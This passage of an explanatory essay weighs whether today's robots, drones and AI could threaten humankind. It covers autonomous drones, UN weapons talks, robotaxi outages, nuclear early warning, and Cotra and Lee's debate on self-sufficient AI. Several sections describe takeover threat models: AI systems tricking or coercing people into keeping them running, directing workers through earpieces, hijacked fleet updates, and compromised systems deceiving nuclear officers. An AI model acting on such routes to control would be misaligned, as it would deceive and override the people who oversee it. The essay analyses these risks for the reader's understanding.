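Human command is also a limited safeguard. Armies have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, including the safety of their own troops, and CSIS found that Ukrainian forces kept humans in charge of decisions to attack. But Small Wars Journal warns that officers in an intense war might come to see removing people from these decisions as a practical necessity. Even if officers keep people in charge, a chain of command offers no protection when the person at the top wants a massacre.

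The best reason to doubt that a small group could do this soon is that it would need thousands of working drones, the explosives to arm them and somewhere to launch them unnoticed. Ukraine found a way to launch drones unnoticed in June 2025, when it smuggled them in trucks close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target. A small group would lack the state resources behind that operation. Export controls may also slow it down, but Russia gets Nvidia's minicomputers through middlemen even though Nvidia doesn't sell them there.

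Automation could also make war less deadly for bystanders. If 15% of drones hit their targets, an army has to launch about 670 to hit 100 targets, and about 570 miss. At 75%, it launches about 130, and about 33 miss. The greater accuracy protects civilians where the targets are lawful and the misses would land among civilians, but it doesn't protect people the attacker means to hit. If the drone at Zaporizhzhia was aiming for the propane tanks, a more precise one might well have killed more people.

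### What the law requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war still apply to them. An attacker has to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, but when a drone picks the target, it may be unclear whether the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer should be held responsible for a mistake.

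Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs how the US military develops and fields autonomous weapons, and evidently doesn't ban them. It requires that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. Small Wars Journal has published a call for clearer guidance on what counts as appropriate, especially where jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon. An officer who judges that a valley contains only enemy vehicles and then releases a swarm over it has exercised some judgment, but much less than one who looks at each vehicle.

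Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference, in Geneva, ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

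Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. The month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the Geneva talks.

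Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Such a ban might keep some weapons out of national arsenals and make them harder for others to buy, but it would need the cooperation of the countries that have just refused to negotiate one.

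### From three deaths to many

The attack on Zaporizhzhia killed three people. To cause mass casualties with weapons like these, an attacker would have to launch many of them in a short time at people in the open or in weak buildings, and the drones would have to find victims faster than defenders could shoot them down or get people under cover. None of this requires a technical breakthrough. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Daniel Thomas, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic, based on two anonymous sources, of preparations that stopped in July. A Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed. The reported aim was to ground flights, but 1,000 such drones sent against crowds would kill about 750 people if each had a 75% chance of killing one person.

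A state can already kill that many people with bombs and missiles. Autonomy changes how many people have to take part in the killing, and perhaps how easily they can deny it afterwards.

At the same rate, killing everyone would take about 11 billion drones, and survivors of the first attacks would be hiding or shooting back. Escalation is a more plausible way for armed robots to threaten humankind. Small Wars Journal describes a possible "flash crash" on the battlefield, named after the sudden market falls that automated trading can cause, in which each side's machines respond to the other's before anyone can intervene. A flash crash between drone swarms would end when the drones ran out, so it could threaten humankind only if it drew in nuclear or other weapons with far greater reach.

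The other possibility is a lasting loss of control. Even a ruler whose robot army never refused an order would need people to make and maintain it. That dependence is especially strong with the drones now in use, because most destroy themselves when they attack and people must build, arm and launch replacements.

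## What the world's present robots could do if all of them turned on people

In 2012 a reader asked the cartoonist Randall Munroe how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In his comic essay *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe assumed that every machine then in existence had new instructions to attack people blindly, but no new technology. He had some relevant experience, since his first job after college was working on robots at NASA.

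Munroe assumes that the robots are hostile and asks what they could do to people. The assumption is useful because the answer doesn't depend on whether robots can think freely. If humankind would easily survive even an attack by all of them, present robots don't threaten it.

### Munroe's audit

In Munroe's scenario, most robots never reach anyone. Laboratory robots charge at the door, crash into it and fall over. The few that get through spend hours in the nearest bathroom attacking a paper towel dispenser they have mistaken for a person. Factory arms are the biggest robots, but they are bolted to the floor, so people can escape by walking away. Bomb-disposal robots are a little more menacing, but few exist and most are probably in storage. Munroe thinks a couple of firefighters could subdue any armed prototype that got loose.

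Cars would do more damage because there are so many of them. Most are parked, and in 2012 few could tell where they were going without a driver, so they would accelerate blindly and mostly hit trees and telephone poles. Munroe estimates that roughly ten million American cars are moving at any moment. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour, which is 100 billion hours of driving spread over the 8,760 hours in a year. The people in those cars would be in real danger, but drivers could still pull the parking brake and steer, because the steering wheel was mechanically linked to the road wheels. Munroe expects a heavy toll, "but not a decisive one".

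Military drones come closest to the killer robots of films, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in their hangars. Of the threats he considers, Munroe thinks only the nuclear arsenal could end civilisation.

### The robots in use now

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, such as moving goods round a warehouse.

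Estimates of the number of humanoid robots vary. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025 (TechNode, 2026), while another firm, IDC, puts the figure at about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). Interact Analysis estimates that more than 20,000 were produced that year, but some of those may not have shipped until 2026.

The figures for 2026 vary even more. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, while an August report in TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 for the same months. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). I-Connect007 reports that Berg Insight estimates only 16,000 for all of 2026. Counterpoint counted more than that in the third quarter alone, so either one of the firms is badly wrong or the two define a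 humanoid differently.

Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. On Counterpoint's figures, reaching 82,000 would take another 44,000 shipments in the last quarter, nearly three times the third quarter's total. If the last quarter only matches the third, shipments for the year will total about 54,000. Adding the 2024 and 2025 shipments gives a world total of 70,000 to 77,000 humanoids, less any that have broken. So 82,000 looks too high for 2026 shipments but is a reasonable upper estimate for all the humanoids in existence.

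Waymo's entire robotaxi fleet is 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). ForkLog (2026) reports that the Chinese company Baidu runs over 1,000 autonomous vehicles in Wuhan.

Entries marked "rough" in the table below are order-of-magnitude estimates. The data have the worst gaps for military machines, because armies rarely publish their stocks and use up small drones almost as fast as factories make them.

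| Machines | Number | Can they move around? | Are they armed? | How long they run | Who recharges and repairs them | What stops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | About 5 million | Mostly not | No | As long as the mains power lasts | Mains power; technicians | A stop button, a power cut, or people stepping out of reach |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025; total uncertain | Mostly, on smooth floors | No | Hours (rough) | Docks or staff; technicians | A stop button or a flight of stairs |
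| Humanoids | 70,000–77,000 by the end of 2026 (estimate) | Yes | Almost none | 1–2 hours | Usually a person | A stop button, a hard push or a flat battery |
| Four-legged robots | Tens of thousands (rough) | Yes, often on stairs too | Very few | 1 to several hours (rough) | Docks or staff; technicians | A stop button, a closed door or a flat battery |
| Robotaxis | Over 5,400 in Waymo's fleet and Baidu's Wuhan fleet; world total higher | Yes, at traffic speed | No, but they are heavy and fast | Several hours of driving (rough) | Depot staff | A remote command or a solid obstacle |
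| Other connected cars | Hundreds of millions (rough) | Yes, but few can drive without a person | No, but they are heavy and fast | Hours of driving (rough) | Owners and garages | Brakes, steering or a solid obstacle |
| Household robots | Tens of millions (rough) | Usually on one floor | No | 1–2 hours (rough) | Many recharge themselves; owners free and repair them | Somebody picking them up |
| Military drones | Millions built a year (rough); stock unknown | Yes, after launch | Many, once soldiers have fitted explosives | Minutes for small attack drones, hours for long-range ones (rough) | Soldiers | Gunfire, nets, or jamming if they need a radio link |
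| Military ground robots | Thousands (rough) | Yes | Some | Hours (rough) | Soldiers | Gunfire, ditches, or jamming if they need a radio link |

Few machines in the table combine numbers, reach and force. The five million factory arms are strong enough to kill but are fixed in place. Robot vacuums are inside people's homes, but they weigh a few kilograms and can't climb onto a chair. Drones can reach people and carry explosives, but a person has to unpack them first.

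### One humanoid for every 100,000 people

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 82,000 humanoids would be one for every 100,000 people, or ten in a city of a million. If each humanoid killed one person before somebody stopped it, 82,000 people would die, about 0.001% of humankind. To kill everyone, each would have to kill 100,000 people, or about fourteen a second over a two-hour battery life.

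Some places have far more robots than the average. The Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, IT Home reports. If all of them attacked on a busy afternoon, the casualties could be serious, particularly among children and in the crush at the exits. But most visitors could outpace a humanoid, and the robots would need charging by evening.

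Many humanoids are also poorly placed for an uprising. Counterpoint Research says that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data. About 19% went to service work such as greeting and guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Small models such as the Unitree G1 dominate the entertainment and research market, so a typical humanoid is closer in size to a child than to an adult.

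Munroe's joke about doors is slightly out of date, since IHMC's humanoid can now walk through them reliably. But most humanoids in laboratories probably still couldn't find their way out of the lab on their own.

### Cars and drones since 2012

Munroe's cars could do little because they couldn't see. A robotaxi can see, and its software detects pedestrians so that it can avoid them. Someone who rewrote that software could use the same detections to steer towards people. Many ordinary cars now also have cameras and automatic steering, but they are much less able to drive through a city on their own.

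There are still few robotaxis. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, one of the deadliest attacks of its kind. If each of 5,400 robotaxis killed as many, about 460,000 people would die. The actual toll would be far lower, because a car is much lighter than a lorry, most streets have no dense crowds, and a car often can't drive on after hitting several people or a lamp post.

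Drones have changed more than cars. Munroe was thinking of large aircraft with a few missiles each, but Ukraine alone built nearly two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. Even if every drone were hostile, not all would be dangerous. Those that rely on a pilot to see are as limited as Munroe's parked cars, and few of Ukraine's had AI features that year. Drones in storage also have no explosives attached and can't arm themselves.

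For a rough estimate of the total, we make the deliberately generous assumption that every drone is armed, airborne and able to find a victim. For cars, we multiply Munroe's figure of ten million moving American cars by five (a guess) to cover the whole world, and assume that one in ten kills somebody.

| Machines | Generous assumption | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million industrial robots | One in a hundred has a person within reach and kills them | 50,000 |
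| 82,000 humanoids | Each kills one person | 82,000 |
| 5,400 robotaxis | Each kills as many as the lorry in Nice | About 460,000 |
| 2 million drones | Three in four kill one person | 1.5 million |
| 50 million moving cars | One in ten kills one person | 5 million |

These estimates add up to about 7 million deaths, roughly a tenth of the number in the Second World War and less than 0.1% of the people alive today. Ordinary cars, mostly with a person at the wheel, account for 5 million of them, and the humanoids that people worry about account for hardly any. The estimates could be ten times too high or too low, and the result would still be mass casualties.

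The estimate leaves out indirect deaths, which is probably its weakest point. If the same attack disabled lorries, warehouses and power stations, hospitals would lose electricity and cities would run short of food. People have survived such shortages in wars and blockades, but not everywhere at once. Recovery would depend on how much equipment, such as older lorries and hand-operated switches, still worked without the compromised software.

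Munroe also assumes his robots have no human helpers, which makes them weaker than robots in a real attack would be. An army that turned its drones on a population would have soldiers to charge, arm and launch them day after day. The robots would then be using force on the army's behalf, and people's safety would depend on the soldiers' willingness to refuse rather than on the robots' batteries running out.

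### One fault in many machines

Munroe doesn't explain how every machine in the world turned hostile on the same day. In 2012 this was fantasy, because an attacker would have had to reprogram most robots one by one. Companies now send updates to thousands of machines over a network, and a single AI model, such as Google's, can control robots from several makers. One fault or hijacked update could therefore affect many robots at once.

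This matters even if the robots are no less reliable on average. Suppose each of Waymo's 4,488 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, one car fails about every two days, and a hundred practically never fail on the same day. If the failures all come from one shared cause, all 4,488 cars fail together about once every 27 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm the people who deal with them.

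The clearest real example so far came in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026) and said the next morning that they suspected a system failure and that nobody was hurt. Along with the official account, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos that showed other vehicles running into the back of some stalled cars.

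The Wuhan outage may not have reached Baidu's whole fleet, though press accounts call it a fleet-wide failure. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 vehicles were affected. With over 1,000 robotaxis in the city, that could be as few as one in ten.

ForkLog reports that one passenger needed half an hour just to reach customer support. Remote help works because robots normally get stuck at different times. If one person looks after sixty robots, all of them fail at once, and each takes two minutes to help, the last one waits two hours.

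An outside failure can also stop a fleet. The Edge Singapore (2026) reports that a number of Waymo's cars stalled mid-ride during a power cut in San Francisco in late 2025. In both companies' fleets, the cars stopped because something they shared failed, so the software didn't have to fail in each car separately.

In both cities the cars stopped, as engineers usually intend when a car can't interpret its surroundings, and a stationary car can do only limited harm. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 concern cars that kept going. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, eight of them drove into closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed lane on the 9th, and it added further restrictions over the next two days. The software could keep a car driving at high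 speed in a closed lane, where people might be repairing the road, although none of the eleven cases caused a collision or an injury.

The second recall was for software that didn't keep a police officer's order to stop in force once the officer was out of view. In May a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle.

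All 4,488 cars had these faults, yet only eleven motorway incidents and one collision became known. A shared fault does damage in many places at once only if something triggers it in all of them together. Closed lanes and hand signals are scattered, so the cars failed one or a few at a time and Waymo had time to respond. A bad update that took effect at midnight, or an attacker's command, would trigger a failure everywhere at once.

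A company can repair its robots over the same network that spread a fault. Waymo had installed an interim fix for the motorway fault on every car in its fleet by 11 November, two days after the last reported cases, without bringing any of them to a garage. Updates don't always fix the problem, though. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that US regulators are investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over a failure to stop for school buses, and that most of the violations happened after an update meant to prevent them. If hijackers controlled the update system, the company might be unable to send a fix at all.

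Governments can stop a fleet too, though more slowly. California barred Waymo's cars from its motorways in November, and Waymo then suspended motorway driving across the United States. After the Wuhan failure, China suspended new permits for driverless cars, including those of Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Such measures work against errors that last for weeks, but an attack would be over before regulators could act.

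For now, the main protection against a worldwide failure is that robots don't all run the same software. A fault in Waymo's cars doesn't affect Baidu's, and neither has anything to do with a welding arm in Stuttgart. Humanoids have less of this protection. AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of those shipped in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, and 55% in the third quarter. Two compromised companies could thus affect over half the world's new humanoids, if they can update them all remotely. (Many belong to researchers who install software of their own.)

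### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because they could kill a large share of humankind within hours and the machines involved wouldn't need to walk, see or recharge.

Much of the process before and after a launch is automated. Satellites and radars scan for missiles, software checks whether a signal resembles an attack, and networks carry warnings up the chain of command and orders down it. A missile guides itself once it is in the air. But people judge whether a warning is real, decide whether to respond and carry out the launch. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders, is generally thought to have left the last step to officers in a bunker.

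Munroe argues that human control of the launch offers less protection than it seems to. People issue the orders, but computers communicate and display information at every level of the decision, and compromised computers could show false information to the people holding the keys. Some of them might ignore a false order, but others would obey it.

Something like this has happened by accident. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. The warning system had no goals of its own and could not have physically hurt him.

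This danger would therefore remain even if the world scrapped all its robots (unless a missile counts as a robot, and Aylett and Vargas think a cruise missile in effect does). It combines the two replies to the original argument, because a machine with no will of its own does the harm, and does it through people who trust what is on their screens. A nuclear war might not kill everyone, since people far from the targets might survive the fallout and the failed harvests, but it could do far more damage than all the robots in the table combined.

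Munroe finds one reason for hope in the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which destroys delicate electronics. An explosion high in the atmosphere does this over a much wider area. Computers tend to be where people are, so machines that attacked cities with nuclear weapons would destroy many of their own kind. That would be a reason to hold back if their goal was to replace humankind, but not if their instructions were only to kill. It also would not prevent a false alarm from a faulty early-warning system.

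In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would keep a program from giving the order, but it would be less help to an officer in Petrov's position, who has a few minutes to decide whether a program's warning is correct.

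## How long the technical limits may last

Robots depend on people to charge and repair them, and AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips. Nothing guarantees that this dependence will last. It would end with what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines this as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

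This is a demanding standard. Just to stay switched on, the systems would need robots to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. Eventually they would need new sources of raw materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says present AI clearly can't do all this.

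Even an AI that knew how to run every machine in the chain would fail if people had kept those jobs for themselves and left it with too few robots. Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between AI being able to do these jobs and being given them, because AI companies are already automating as much of their own work as they can. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

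### Extinction and self-sufficiency

Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". This is a good argument about a system that needs to outlast people, either because it values its own survival or because its goal takes a long time to achieve.

The self-sufficiency such a system needs depends on the goal. Most power stations would probably stop within days or weeks without staff, but a small data centre with solar panels, batteries and a stock of spare parts might run for years. A system that needed to run for only a few more years could therefore be much less self-sufficient than Cotra's definition requires. It could also start with too few robots if it built the rest before the first ones broke down.

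The argument doesn't cover a system that is indifferent to its own survival, such as one that has nothing left to do once it has released a virus. It also doesn't cover people who use AI to kill, because a group that used AI to design a pathogen would not need the AI to outlive the victims. Some groups have wanted to bring about the end of the world, including Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

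Cotra also applies the argument only to extinction. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take permanent control of the world without being self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work. She also thinks the systems could trick or force people into building whatever they lacked.

### What divides Cotra and Lee

In their 2026 conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years, and in her essay she wrote that it might happen within five. Lee thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

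Lee's main reason is his experience with delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that travelled at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he can't think of any major breakthrough they needed.

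Cotra asked Lee whether it would be reasonable to project robot production forward to the number AI would need if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes fairly predictable once it gets going. They therefore disagree largely about whether today's humanoids are an early version of such a robot, so that the doubling has already begun, or whether nobody has built one yet.

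How long the limits last depends partly on whether robots are held back mainly by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software, which she thinks was also the main limit on self-driving cars. If she is right, robots could become useful quickly, because a better model could control hardware that already exists. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, he says, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force.

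Having a person operate the robot in place of its AI is one way to separate the body's limits from the AI's. When Google did this in July 2026, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points. The body could evidently do more than it did under the AI's control, which supports Cotra's view, but the gain was modest.

Tesla's experience with Optimus, its humanoid, suggests that robots lack both. In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability all still needed work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to withstand constant wear.

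Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more concerned about repair costs. A human body can work for decades, but the prototype robot he imagines costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Musk says Tesla still has to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month.

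Repairs matter even more for self-sufficiency, because robots would have to do them. Suppose a robot works for *W* hours between breakdowns, and each repair, including making the parts, takes *R* hours of robot work. The fleet then spends a share *R*/*W* of its working time repairing itself. With 100 hours between breakdowns and 20 hours per repair, the share is a fifth. If each repair takes more than 100 hours, the robots break down faster than they can repair each other, however large the fleet is.

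### Chip factories and the people who run them

Cotra expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of Taiwan's chip workers because doing so would be profitable. Lee isn't sure it would be. A factory without people would save thousands of salaries, but he doubts it would make chips much faster, and he suspects the routine work is mostly automated already. People remain partly because machines break down, sometimes in the middle of the night.

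Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, replied that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build chip factories in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of their chips. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to automate chip factories, but Collier pointed out that they have less incentive to train AI for each job at the thousands of obscure suppliers those factories depend on.

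Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would learn the obscure jobs along with the common ones, much as language models learned to write code, essays and history answers from the same broad training. Faced with an unfamiliar job, they would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. That seems plausible while factories are running normally and can tolerate some spoiled batches, but it is less convincing if everyone has just died, because the robots would have to learn before their spare parts ran out.

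Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain, work out how many of those people could die without affecting the AI, and track the number over time. Cotra points out that even if AI still needed a few thousand people, coercing a small group or finding willing defectors might be enough to keep it running.

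People could also lose control to an AI that directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this weaker milestone could come a decade or more before robots can replace those workers. The workers would need little expertise because the AI would tell them exactly what to do. Software already gives some warehouse workers spoken instructions through a headset, although managers set the goals and the workers can resign. The clumsiness of robots does little to delay this milestone, which depends more on how good the AI's instructions are and whether people can refuse them.

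Robots might not be the only way for AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny machines that reproduce themselves. She doesn't think anyone can justify giving this a very low probability. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some way, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch.

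Both named signs that would change their minds, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* cites the research firm IDC, which found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, while the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600. But most of these robots went to research and entertainment, so the growth in shipments is weak evidence that they can replace workers.

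Cotra said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would push her forecast later, and Google's models have kept improving. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she published a piece in March titled "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", in which she wrote that AI was already starting to meet predictions she had made in January. This supports her view that robots' software is improving fast, but it isn't evidence about hardware such as gears and fingertips.

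### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some market researchers badly underestimated how many humanoids companies would ship. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) also predicted shipments of 38,000 in 2030. Omdia already counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). By Counterpoint's count, companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, about four years earlier than Omdia had predicted.

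Others have raised their forecasts. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 figure for China from 28,000 to 50,000. In April, IDC (2026) forecast global shipments of 510,000 in 2030, and it has since raised that to 750,000. Some of the newer figures may be too high. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) projected in August that China alone would produce over 100,000 humanoids this year.

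Tesla's targets for Optimus were far too optimistic. They were 5,000 robots in 2025 and 100,000 in 2026, according to Future Markets' *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2026-2036*. In October 2026, Tesla announced that it had built its first "production-quality bots", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla disclosed no figures for output, orders or revenue.

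Tesla's dates for Optimus have also slipped. In January 2026, Musk said Tesla would start selling the robot to the public by the end of 2027, according to *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By October, the end of 2027 was instead the date for the first deliveries to other companies. In December, EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* reported the fourth quarter of 2027 as his target for large-scale production.

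So Lee's rule that physical things take longer than people expect has held up well for how soon robots become useful, but badly for how soon companies can build them in large numbers. Companies made and sold many thousands of humanoids before the machines could do much work.

Experts' forecasts have changed too. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. He says that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime", and that two years ago he said maybe 10 years. His expected date moved much closer between those two answers but has hardly changed since. Ten years from 2024 is 2034, which is within his present range of 2031 to 2036.

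Brooks expects today's humanoids to fail, but he thinks the successful robots of about 2040 will have wheels, several arms and possibly five-fingered hands, and that people will still call them humanoids. If such robots were reliable enough, they could maintain a power station as well as two-legged robots could. His forecast therefore doesn't imply that AI will go on needing people.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
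|---|---|---|
| Brooks | September 2025 and January 2026 | Robot hands still far worse than human ones after 2036; successful robots on wheels by about 2040 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | 2026 | Less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI by 2046; median about 2076 |
| Interact Analysis | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of humanoids takes off after 2032; over 700,000 a year shipped for real-world work by 2035 |
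| IDC, as reported by Yeniçağ | 2026 | 750,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 |
| Berg Insight, as reported by I-Connect007 | 2026 | 26 million humanoids shipped in 2040 |
| Tan | November 2026 | Robots in daily life between 2031 and 2036 |

Many of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different things. Robots could be folding laundry in ordinary homes by 2034, as Tan expects, and still need human mechanics in 2076.

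### How much the growth rate matters

Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million or even a billion cheap, easily repaired humanoids. An output of 100 million a year would be slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes. If output starts at *n* a year and multiplies by *g* every year, it reaches *N* a year after

*t* = ln(*N*/*n*) / ln(*g*) years.

Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship 82,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, they would reach 100 million a year in about ten years. But companies shipped only about 2,500 in 2024, so the projection implies a 33-fold increase in two years, or growth of about 5.7 times each year. If that rate continued, shipments would reach 100 million a year in about four years.

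| Yearly growth in output | Years to 100 million a year, starting from 82,000 | Starting from 54,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| 2 times | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| 4 times | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 5.7 times | 4.1 | 4.3 |

The lower starting figure is closer to what companies will probably ship this year, but using it changes the result little. The result depends heavily on the future growth rate, which nobody knows.

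The growth rate of 5.7 times a year is a poor basis for a forecast because it comes from a tiny base and unusual customers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. If that trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but they call the present growth "probably anomalous" because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Growth of 5.7 times a year can't last in any case, because two years after output reached 100 million robots a year, it would pass three billion, or more than one new robot for every three people on Earth.

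The supply of gears would limit production much sooner. A humanoid's joints need reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. According to Denain and Rivière, a fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and about three million are made worldwide each year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. If production grew 5.7-fold a year, it would reach this limit in about a year.

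Better hands make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Tesla hopes to make 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, which is twice what the present supply could support even for simpler robots. Manufacturers can expand production, since reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision that chips do. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

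Annual doubling is not a forecast either. Growth could be slower if researchers and theme parks buy all the humanoids they want before factories find a use for them, or faster if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, where such a leap causes a surge in demand at the end of 2027, new factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker.

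They think that if demand surged, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Annual doubling from 82,000 would give 1.3 million in 2030, while growth of 5.7 times a year would give about 87 million, so their estimates are much closer to the slower rate. But the estimates mostly leave out robots building other robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

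### Units shipped and units that work

Shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do. According to Interact Analysis, only about 10% of the roughly 20,000 humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. IDC likewise found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to practise tasks and produce training data, so its first large batch may do hardly any useful work.

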